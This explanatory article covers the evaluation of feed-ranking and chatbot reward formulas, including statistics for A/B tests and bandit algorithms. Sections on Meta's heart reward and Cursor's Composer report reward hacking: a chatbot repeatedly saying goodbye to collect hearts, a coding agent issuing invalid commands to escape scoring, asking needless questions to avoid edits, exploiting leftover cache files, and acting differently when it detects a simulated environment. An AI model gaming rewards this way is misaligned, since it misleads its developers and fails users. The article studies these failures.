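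Facebook could also lower the scores of posts that its algorithms classified as bad, but this failed for the posts with the highest scores. Scores had no upper limit, and a few reached a billion, so a post could stay at the top of the feed even after Facebook halved its score. Another multiplier, for live video, went as high as 600 until Facebook capped it at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

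Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, said in response to the reports that any optimisation will get "exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways. Engagement still dominates the major feeds, but Meta has since added predicted survey answers to its formula for short videos, and staff from several platforms have said that such predictions can improve retention.

### What users engage with and what they say they want

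*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, 806 consenting users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated each tweet and said whether they wanted to be shown others like it. The tweets appeared in random order, and participants did not know which list each one came from.

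The differences below come from Milli, Carroll and colleagues' 2023 preprint. They are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much the ratings vary in the chronological list.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
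| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomised tests found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. A company that chose its ranking by time spent would therefore keep engagement ranking, but it would show the newest tweets first if it chose by what users said about political tweets.

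Milli and colleagues then built a third list from each person's roughly twenty tweets, putting the ones they said they wanted at the top. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement list, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Tweets hostile to the other side stayed about as common. Using low hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets largely fixed this. However, nobody used the third list as a feed, and half the tweets it drew on came from the engagement algorithm. To run a real feed this way, a platform would also have to predict the answers of people it hadn't surveyed, which platforms find difficult.

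X's feed algorithm may be showing people posts they object to because it gives replies so much weight. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. People's values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with those in posts the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well. The posts they replied to hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. X's code from 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like, and the weights disclosed in August 2026 still make it ten times. The evidence that replies are responsible is thin, with 961 recorded actions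 by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test. One such test would be to lower the reply weight for a random group of users.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Unlike those two studies, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed what people saw in their feeds. It ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election with 9,386 consenting Americans. A browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 posts on Facebook, Reddit and X and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition.

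They measured affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party relative to one's own, with an index of how warmly people felt towards each party and how comfortable they would be having friends from the other party.

| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
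| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' voters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 SD |

Together, the five reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the amount it grows in the United States in two and a half years on average. An earlier experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), used the same kind of extension for ten days and found a drop of about 2 points. Large experiments run with Meta had found no effect on polarisation from changes such as chronological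 feeds and fewer reshared posts.

The other results make it hard to name a winner. Compared with the platforms' own rankings, the alternatives cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 SD), mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. If time were the only test, the alternatives would pass on X and fail on Facebook. They would pass on both if the test were polarisation, and fail if it were users' experiences. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can't all be at the point where any gain for society must lose them business. The increase on X supports this, at least if X wants people to spend more time there. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford guesses that X's feed had become so infuriating that the alternatives were a relief, but Stray admits that the team doesn't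 know why active time rose.

The polarisation result is also the least secure of the main findings. It passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, but the researchers tested ten outcomes, and ten independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time if nothing had changed. On the other hand, all five estimates pointed the same way, and the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, since politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write differently, but their experiment couldn't test that.

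### Different weights for different users

The News Feed formula makes separate predictions for each viewer but gives everyone the same weights. Che and colleagues describe a personalised value model, in which the weights vary too:

$$V(x, z) = w_x^{\top}\phi(x, z)$$

Here $\phi(x,z)$ is the list of predictions for user $x$ and post $z$, and $w_x$ is that user's set of weights. Comments might get a high weight for a user who chats with family in them and a low weight for one who mostly gets into fights there.

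A platform has to pool people in the experiment, because one user's behaviour is far too noisy for a separate A/B test on each person. It gives different weights to users with different characteristics, estimates how the effect of the weights depends on those characteristics, and then predicts the best weights for each user, including people who weren't in the test. Letham and colleagues suggest the same approach for video uploads, where the best settings depend on the speed of the connection. Che and colleagues tried it for feeds, but only in a simulation with invented users, over five rounds.

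Weights learned this way are personal only in a limited sense, because the company still chooses the outcome and the experiment finds the weights that produce the most of it from each person. If the outcome is time spent and someone stays longest when angry, their personal weights will favour posts that make them angry. The feed that lets people set their own weights on nineteen values avoids this. Several members of the Challenge team are now working on something similar for the social network Bluesky, as they explain in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Their project, GreenEarth, will let users pick from a range of prosocial feeds or build their own.

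## Comparing language models trained on different rewards

A chatbot developer can test far fewer candidates live than a feed engineer can, and Meta's test of Love Reactions had only three. That test is a good one to study because its candidates differed only in the weight on predicted Love. Han and colleagues call them Baseline (0), Moderate (0.1) and Aggressive (0.3).

### A reward made from hearts

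Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which they do for about one response in a thousand. Before training on this signal, Han and colleagues checked whether people who send hearts keep using the chatbot, by comparing new users' first day with their activity 8 to 14 days later. Users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of their first-day responses had 8% higher odds of still being active, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These figures adjust for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day. But the data are observational, so the link could still arise because keen users both send more hearts and stay longer.

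The researchers then trained a reward model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation and a label for whether the last response got a heart. They oversampled responses with hearts so that these made up a tenth of the examples. On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model ranked a response with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. It gave high scores to warm, encouraging farewells and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Training on it would therefore probably change the chatbot's tone much more than its accuracy.

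All three chatbots started from the same version of Llama 3, Meta's language model. During training, the model wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best. Each reward had its own prompts. For example, the safety reward used attempts to get harmful answers, and Love used real users' messages. Giving Love more weight left less of the training for the other two rewards.

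### What the heavier weights did

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

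The heart rates come from the live test. The researchers measured helpfulness and safety offline by running fixed sets of prompts through each chatbot.

Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for Moderate and 16% for Aggressive. Those percentages are hard to interpret, because only differences between scores mean anything in a Bradley-Terry model. Adding 10 to every score would leave the model's predictions unchanged and turn the 16% into 2%. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a better idea of the size. A gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer Baseline's answer to Moderate's about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means that they would prefer it to Aggressive's about 56% of the time. (This treats every prompt as if it had the average gap.)

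Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The two Love-trained chatbots wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, though their answers were about as long as before. They also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as Baseline. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. Baseline offered support and asked what was on their mind. The higher-scoring answer added that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources, but didn't end with a question.

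The models learned to say goodbye more often because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have a heart. People often send one to close a conversation. Aggressive did this most. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, then did the same after the next message. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward through behaviour that its designers didn't want. The researchers saw no such repetition in Moderate, although its rate of goodbyes had nearly tripled.

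### Forecasting hearts without users

The Love reward model can also predict the result of a live test. Han and colleagues scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes Meta had measured in A/B tests in how often users gave hearts. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, this estimate is uncertain, but even the low end of the usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.8. Meta could therefore use the score to reject candidates likely to get fewer hearts before testing them on users.

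None of those ten versions had been trained on Love, and optimising any metric can weaken its link with what it predicts. The link mostly held here. The reward model scored Moderate 18% above Baseline and Aggressive 33% above, while hearts in the live test rose by 9.7% and 28%, respectively. It ranked them in the right order, and both forecasts fall within the live test's margins of error. But the researchers warn that slower outcomes, such as retention, are much harder to forecast this way.

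### Why the winner was not the best choice

Aggressive clearly won the live test, but Han and colleagues thought Moderate struck the better balance. They judged that Aggressive had lost too much helpfulness, as measured by a reward model trained on annotators' choices, and they noticed from reading its conversations that it kept saying goodbye. The extra hearts showed only that the training had worked, so choosing between 0.1 and 0.3 required other evidence and a judgement about how much helpfulness to give up.

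The retention figures also give little support to Aggressive. Suppose that hearts do cause people to return, and that each increase of ten percentage points in the share of responses that get a heart raises the odds of returning by 8%. An increase from 0.1% to 0.128% would then raise those odds by about 0.02%. A small loss of helpfulness could easily lower them by more. Meta could have checked by comparing retention between the arms, which would also have tested the models on something other than the training signal.

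Counting hearts per response can also mislead when one chatbot tends to end conversations. If a user sends one heart after ten responses, the rate is 10%. If the chatbot says goodbye after five and the user still sends one heart, the rate is 20%. Some of Aggressive's lift could have come from shorter conversations instead of happier users. Counting hearts per user would help separate the two.

### A million prompts from far fewer people

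With a million prompts in each arm, the test looks big enough to settle almost anything. But hearts are so rare that the comparison between Moderate and Baseline comes down to about 1,097 hearts against 1,000. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, Han and colleagues calculate its standard error, which is how much the difference would typically vary if they repeated the test:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{N} + \frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{N}}$$

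Here $p_t$ is the heart rate for the chatbot being tested, $p_c$ is Baseline's rate, and $N$ is a million. The result is about 46 hearts per million. Moderate's lead of 97 is 2.12 times that, just above the conventional threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval for its lift runs from 0.7% to 18.7%.

The formula treats every prompt as a separate coin toss. Meta randomised users, though, and prompts from one user tend to be alike. Someone who likes sending hearts may send several, and they all count for the same arm. A million prompts from 100,000 people therefore contain less information than a million prompts from a million people. The design effect $D$ is the factor by which this increases the variance. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give the formula for the simplest case, in which every user writes $m$ prompts:

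$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between users. If users don't differ, $\rho$ is 0, so the usual standard error is right. If each user always responds the same way, $\rho$ is 1, and more responses from the same users don't reduce the standard error.

The standard error grows by $\sqrt{D}$, so Moderate's lead stays significant only while $2.12/\sqrt{D}$ is at least 1.96. That puts the limit at

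$$D = \left(\frac{2.12}{1.96}\right)^2 \approx 1.17$$

Even a small correlation between responses to the same user can make the interval for Moderate's lift include zero. Suppose everyone writes ten prompts, and one user in twenty sends all the hearts, giving them to 2% of the responses they receive. The overall rate is then 0.1%, as in Meta's data, $\rho$ is about 0.019, and $D$ is 1.17. If instead one user in fifty sends all the hearts, giving them to 5% of the responses they receive, $D$ is 1.44 and the interval runs from about −1% to 20%.

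Aggressive's lift is much safer, because it would stay significant up to a design effect of about 9. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (Bakshy and Eckles, 2013) used real Facebook clicks to compare randomly assigned groups of users who had all received the same service, so a sound method should find a significant difference only about 5% of the time. Treating a user's clicks on search results as independent gave false alarms in nearly half the comparisons with two weeks of data, which corresponds to a design effect of about 8. Hearts are much rarer than clicks, which tends to keep $\rho$ lower, so Aggressive's lift is very probably real. Moderate's probably is too, since a third of the weight should have some of the effect, but its own live result is only weak evidence.

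Meta could correct the calculation without running another test. Under the method Deng and colleagues recommend, it would total each user's hearts and prompts, divide the average number of hearts by the average number of prompts to get the heart rate, and estimate the uncertainty from the variation between users. In a simulation with 1,000 users who differed in how much they browsed and clicked, the true standard error was 0.0090. Treating page views as independent gave an estimate of 0.0052, while the per-user method gave 0.0091.

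Only one chatbot was trained at each weight, and a second training run with the same weight could have produced a somewhat different one. Adding more users wouldn't remove this source of chance. Heart rates, goodbyes and helpfulness all changed steadily with the weight, so the main pattern is unlikely to be a fluke of training. But it would take repeated runs to tell how much of the gap between 0.1 and 0.3 was due to the weight.

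### Making some rewards a condition for others

Meta added its rewards together, so enough Love could make up for a less helpful answer. Han and colleagues suggest that future work let the chatbot earn Love only where its helpfulness is already high. A "bye" would then earn Love when the user wanted to leave, but not in reply to a question.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe a similar idea at RedNote, a Chinese social platform whose search service writes answers from users' posts and web pages. They divide the rewards into two groups. Bottom-line scores measure things like factual accuracy and format. Behavioural scores measure whether the answer is rich, concise and useful. Instead of adding everything up, they multiply a bottom-line factor $B$ by $U$, the weighted average of the behavioural scores:

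$$R = B \times U, \qquad B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{s_i + 0.01}{1.01}\right)$$

Each $s_i$ is one of $n$ bottom-line scores between 0 and 1, and the 0.01 keeps the logarithm finite when a score is 0. Suppose there are three bottom-line scores. A lively answer scores 0 on accuracy, 1 on the other two and 1 for behaviour. A duller answer scores 1 on all three and 0.6 for behaviour. If the developer averages the two groups, the lively answer gets 0.83 and the duller one 0.80. With the multiplied reward, the lively answer gets 0.21 and the duller one 0.60. The penalty for failing one criterion shrinks as developers add more. With nine bottom-line scores, a complete failure on one would cut the reward by only about 40%.

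Wu and colleagues trained one model with the multiplied reward and another with a weighted sum. The first model scored higher on accuracy (0.984 against 0.971) and much higher on its use of evidence (0.709 against 0.586), but slightly lower on basic answer quality. These scores came from the same system that supplied the training rewards, so they have the same problem as Meta's hearts. In a blind comparison of answers to 1,000 queries, human experts also preferred the multiplied version to several alternatives.

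RedNote then ran a live test, randomly assigning users to groups that each received a tenth of its traffic. The published results compare the model trained on the multiplied reward with RedNote's model before any reinforcement learning. The share of sessions in which people kept the answer on screen for more than five seconds rose by 1.03%, and people searched again straight away 2.81% less often. This is good evidence for the training as a whole, but the results don't include the weighted-sum model, so they can't show that users are better off with the multiplied reward.

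### Training on users' reactions as they arrive

An A/B test normally ends before the developer trains the next version. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, has shortened the gap to hours. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

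$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best if it shows a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. In this value model, one good suggestion makes up for three bad ones. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50% and the editor would interrupt less. Data on which suggestions programmers accept can teach the model to estimate $p$, but it can't show how much to penalize an interruption.

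The training makes suggestions more likely if they earn a high reward and less likely if they earn a low one. In symbols, the average reward $J$ changes with the model's parameters $\theta$ according to

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

where $s$ is the code on the screen, $a$ is the suggestion and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model makes it. The average is over suggestions from the current model. As soon as Cursor updates the model, its data describe the previous one, so it has to deploy the update to collect more. A full round takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, programmers accepted about as many as before and had fewer useless ones to ignore.

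Composer, Cursor's larger model, carries out whole programming tasks. It reads files, runs commands and edits code, mostly learning from simulated sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for correct and concise code, for style and for clear communication, plus penalties for habits like leaving items on a to-do list unfinished. It also charges for effort, measured by a mix $x$ of text written, tools used and turns taken:

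$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, for example, the first three units of effort add 2 to the penalty, but three more units after the first 99 add only 0.3. Users mind a delay more on a quick fix than on a task that takes hours. Engineers also add rewards during training when they notice unwanted behavior. At one point Composer began leaving long reasoning in code comments, and at another it started using the terminal for everything.

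Simulated sessions can copy a programmer's computer well but have more trouble copying the programmer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who works on Composer, says the model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and then behaves differently. Cursor also finds that scores on public tests reflect real usefulness only loosely, partly because the tests describe tasks so fully. The typical task in Cursor's own benchmark has a 390-character description and requires changes to 181 lines of code. Two well-known public benchmarks have descriptions at least three times as long, but their typical task requires changes to only 7 to 10 lines.

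*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor's engineers also train Composer on real users, in cycles of four steps.

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. It updates the model.
3. It runs the new version through its benchmarks to catch any serious decline.
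4. It releases the new version, as little as five hours after the last one.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the improved model's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

Cursor constantly deploys new versions, but all of them are trained on the same reward, so the process shows which behaviour earns more of that reward. It doesn't compare value models the way Meta did. To judge a change to the reward, Cursor still needs to randomise users between versions trained on the old and new rewards. Comparing this afternoon's version with this morning's isn't enough, because different people use the editor at different times for different work.

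### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects and scores reactions. But they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so a hack that fails them "essentially becomes a bug report".

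Cursor used to discard any session in which Composer called a tool, such as the terminal, with an invalid command. Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing an invalid command on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In the second case, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user to clarify the task. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never made asking too many worse than editing. Without a change to the reward, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor changed the reward, and the share stabilised.

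Neither example supports the argument very well. Cursor was discarding the sessions in which tasks failed after a broken command, so any annoyance those users felt had no effect on the training. Jackson and colleagues write that they caught the needless questions "through monitoring", which also works without users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted function and worked out part of the answer from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct missing code. Cursor found both tricks with AI tools that examine the model's behaviour.

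The argument holds for faults that users notice quickly and respond to in a way the developer records. If Composer writes a function that crashes, the programmer will probably delete it within minutes, which lowers a reward based on whether code survives. But the programmer may keep a working function with a security hole for months. Cursor's feedback usually arrives within an hour, so that code would receive a good score long before anyone found the hole.

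Users can also respond well to reward hacking. Meta's users gave Aggressive 28% more hearts while it was saying goodbye too often, and the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 also did well in its live test. RedNote's older model told a user that bacteria were causing the bumps on their plant's leaves and recommended an antibiotic, but the cause was a fungus, which antibiotics don't treat. A reader who trusted that answer could easily have spent more than five seconds on it, which would have counted as a success. To find mistakes this serious, Wu and colleagues have people check a sample of RedNote's answers every day rather than relying on users' reactions.

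## Deciding how many users to test on and which candidate to try next

A developer who has chosen the candidates and the outcome metric still has to decide how many people to test on. The test needs enough people that a worse candidate is unlikely to win by chance, but a test larger than that gives thousands of people a worse version unnecessarily. With more than two candidates, the developer also has to decide how to divide users among them and whether to change the division as results come in.

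### How many users a comparison needs

Suppose the current chatbot solves 60% of users' tasks and a new one solves 61%. The developer first fixes two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a difference of the expected size when it is real. If each user brings one task, the number of users needed in each arm is

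$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, and the $z$ values come from the normal distribution, with 1.96 for 5% significance and 0.84 for 80% power. The numerator is 7.85 × 0.478, or 3.75, and the denominator is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, so each arm needs about 37,500 users.

The size of the gap matters most because the formula squares it. Detecting a gap of two points takes about 9,300 users per arm, half a point takes 150,000, and a tenth of a point takes 3.8 million. Rare outcomes also require large samples. If Moderate, Meta's chatbot with the smaller weight on Love, really did raise hearts from 1,000 to 1,097 per million responses, a test with 80% power would need about 1.75 million independent responses per arm. With a million, Meta had only about a 56% chance of a significant result.

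The developer has to guess the gap before the test. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that planning for too small an effect commits the developer to a long experiment, while planning for too large an effect means the test will probably miss the real one. Developers may therefore be tempted to start the test and watch the results as they arrive.

### Looking early and testing many versions

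The 5% error rate assumes that the developer checks the results only once, at the planned end of the test. Even if both arms get the same chatbot, the measured difference drifts up and down randomly, so each extra check is another chance to find a significant difference where none exists. If the developer checks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate is about 14%. With twenty checks it is about 25%, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

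Adding arms also makes false alarms more likely. If the developer compares four new chatbots with the current one, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can approach 20%. A simple fix is to test each at 1.25%, but this raises the number of users needed to detect a one-point gap from 37,500 to about 53,000 per arm.

Always-valid tests solve the problem of repeated looks. The version that Johari and colleagues recommend keeps a running ratio:

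$$\Lambda_n = \int \frac{f_\theta(\text{data})}{f_0(\text{data})}\, dH(\theta)$$

The denominator is the probability of the data so far if the chatbots are equally good. The numerator is the probability of the same data if the true difference is $\theta$, averaged over a range of plausible differences $H$. The developer announces a difference as soon as the ratio reaches 20.

This works because, if the chatbots are equal, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets, so its average stays at 1. The gambler can't have more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, or the average would be above £1. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however often the developer looks.

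*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compares ordinary and always-valid tests in a simulated survey where nothing had any effect. The simulated analyst checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while always-valid tests kept the rate below 5%. An always-valid test is less likely to detect a given effect with a given number of users, but it can stop early when the effect is larger than expected. Companies evidently find this tradeoff worthwhile. Johari and colleagues' method went into a commercial testing platform in January 2015, and Adobe offers a similar service, which Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*.

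Knowing when to give up on a candidate is also useful. In *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*, Ho and Thomas (2026) describe the test they use at the software company Atlassian, which has two stopping points. With their usual settings, they declare a win when the data are 16 times as likely under the hoped-for improvement as under no effect, and give up when the data are nearly five times as likely under no effect. Atlassian's experiments typically needed 45.5% fewer users than a test with a fixed number of users would have, and more than three quarters of the decisions were to give up. Most new features on large platforms don't produce a significant improvement, so abandoning them quickly frees many users for the next test.

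### Serving users well during the test

With several candidates, the developer can send more users to the ones that are doing well. Algorithms for this are called bandit algorithms, after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different unknown rates. Their usual measure of cost is regret, the total loss from having used worse candidates while finding out which was best:

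$$\text{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^\star - \mu_{A_t})$$

The best candidate's average outcome is $\mu^\star$, and $\mu_{A_t}$ is the average outcome for the candidate that user $t$ received. Suppose five chatbots, A to E, solve 60%, 58%, 56%, 54% and 50% of tasks. Each user who gets E adds 0.10 to the regret, so a thousand such users mean about 100 fewer solved tasks than if they had all gotten A. Regret depends only on the chosen outcome metric, so if the metric were hearts, a chatbot that charmed people with early goodbyes would lower the regret.

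The upper confidence bound algorithm gives each new user the candidate with the highest optimistic score. In the standard version, which Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, the score is

$$\text{score}_k = \hat\mu_k + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_k}}$$

The first term is the candidate's average so far. The second is a bonus that shrinks as more users try the candidate ($n_k$ is their number, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, about 0.5 here). A candidate can therefore earn another user either by doing well or by being little tested. If the observed success rates match the true ones, the position after 10,000 users is roughly this:

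| Chatbot | Success rate | Users so far | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 6,070 | 2.75 | 62.75 |
| B | 58% | 2,040 | 4.75 | 62.75 |
| C | 56% | 1,010 | 6.75 | 62.75 |
| D | 54% | 600 | 8.76 | 62.76 |
| E | 50% | 280 | 12.83 | 62.83 |

The next few users get E, because so few people have tried it that it could still turn out to be good. Then its bonus drops and the algorithm switches to another chatbot. The regret so far is about 145 failed tasks, compared with 440 if each chatbot had received 2,000 users. Thompson sampling, a popular alternative, randomly draws a plausible success rate for each candidate and uses the candidate with the highest draw. Other variants limit how far results may fall below the current system's while the algorithm learns.

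### Finding the best candidate

If the developer mainly wants to be sure which chatbot is best, starving the weaker ones of users gets in the way. Successive elimination gives every remaining candidate the same number of users and drops a candidate once the evidence rules it out. Suppose the developer plans eight looks, at 1,000 users per candidate, then 2,000, then 4,000 and so on, doubling each time. Five candidates and eight looks make forty intervals. For a total error of at most 5%, each interval can extend this far on either side of the observed rate:

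$$r(n) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 40 / 0.05)}{2n}} \approx \frac{1.92}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The developer drops a chatbot when the top of its interval is below the bottom of the leader's. If the observed rates again match the true ones, the test goes like this:

1. At 1,000 users each, the intervals extend 6.1 points either way and all five chatbots survive.
2. At 2,000, they extend 4.3 points. E could be as good as 54.3%, but A is at least 55.7%, so E goes.
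3. D goes at 8,000 and C at 16,000.
4. At 64,000, B could be as good as 58.8%, but A is at least 59.2%. A wins.

The one-over-gap-squared rule applies here too. Removing a chatbot takes about $14.8/\Delta^2$ users, where $\Delta$ is how far it trails the leader. B therefore needs 25 times as many users as E, apart from rounding up to the next planned look. The whole test uses 154,000 people, and the table shows how other methods would have used the same number.

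| Chatbot | Equal split | Upper confidence bound | Successive elimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (60%) | 30,800 | 140,900 | 64,000 |
| B (58%) | 30,800 | 8,500 | 64,000 |
| C (56%) | 30,800 | 2,800 | 16,000 |
| D (54%) | 30,800 | 1,300 | 8,000 |
| E (50%) | 30,800 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Regret (failed tasks) | 6,800 | 410 | 2,600 |

The upper confidence bound algorithm has by far the lowest regret, but its results don't establish whether A is better than B. B's interval, based on only 8,500 users, still reaches 60.1% and overlaps with A's. Which method is better depends on how much the winner will be used after the test. If it will handle a hundred million tasks, choosing B by mistake would mean two million more failures, so it is worth accepting an extra 2,200 failures during the test to be more confident in the choice. If the candidates are headlines for a story that nobody will read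 tomorrow, the winner won't be used after the test, so low regret matters more.

More flexible versions drop the fixed schedule. The method in *Exploration in the Limit* (2026) keeps an always-valid set of candidates that might still be the best, and the developer can stop once only one is left. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) also reduces the effort each measurement takes. Its method gives every case an easily obtained proxy score, audits some of the cases to estimate how far the scores are off, and stops once the leader's corrected interval no longer overlaps any other candidate's.

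### Side-by-side preferences

In some tests, a user sees two answers and chooses the better one. Duelling bandits are algorithms for this kind of feedback. In each round, the algorithm picks two candidates, and its only feedback is which one won. The usual goal is to find the Condorcet winner, the candidate that would beat each of the others more than half the time.

One common approach computes an optimistic win rate for every pair, again by adding a bonus to the observed rate that shrinks as the pair duels more. It picks a champion that could still plausibly beat all the others, then picks the challenger with the highest optimistic win rate against that champion. Suppose A is the champion, and B has won 48% of many duels against it, while D has won 40% of a few. B's bonus is only 7 points and D's is 25, so D gets the next duel, with an optimistic rate of 65% to B's 55%. Once there is enough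 evidence that A beats every other candidate, the algorithm pairs A with itself, which ends the experimentation.

Duels can take fewer users than separate arms, because the same person judges both answers to the same question. Detecting that one chatbot wins 52% of duels takes about 4,900 duels. But there may be no Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate that beats every other candidate head to head. If a third of users rank three chatbots A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this cycle, because it gives each candidate a single score. Duels also can't measure later outcomes, such as whether the user comes back next week, because the user has seen both answers and the outcome can't be attributed to either one.

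### Candidates that are still learning

The candidates so far have been fully trained. A developer could instead train several chatbots at once, each on a different reward, and put more training into the promising ones. Ordinary bandit algorithms aren't designed for this, because a candidate's average performance changes as it learns, and it learns only when the algorithm picks it. This problem is called online model selection.

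Regret balancing tries to keep the total regret from each learner about equal. A bad learner accumulates regret quickly, so it gets fewer turns than a good one. *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan, 2020) introduced the idea, but its method needs in advance a figure for how much regret the best learner could have. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate guess for each learner and drops any learner whose regret exceeds its guess.

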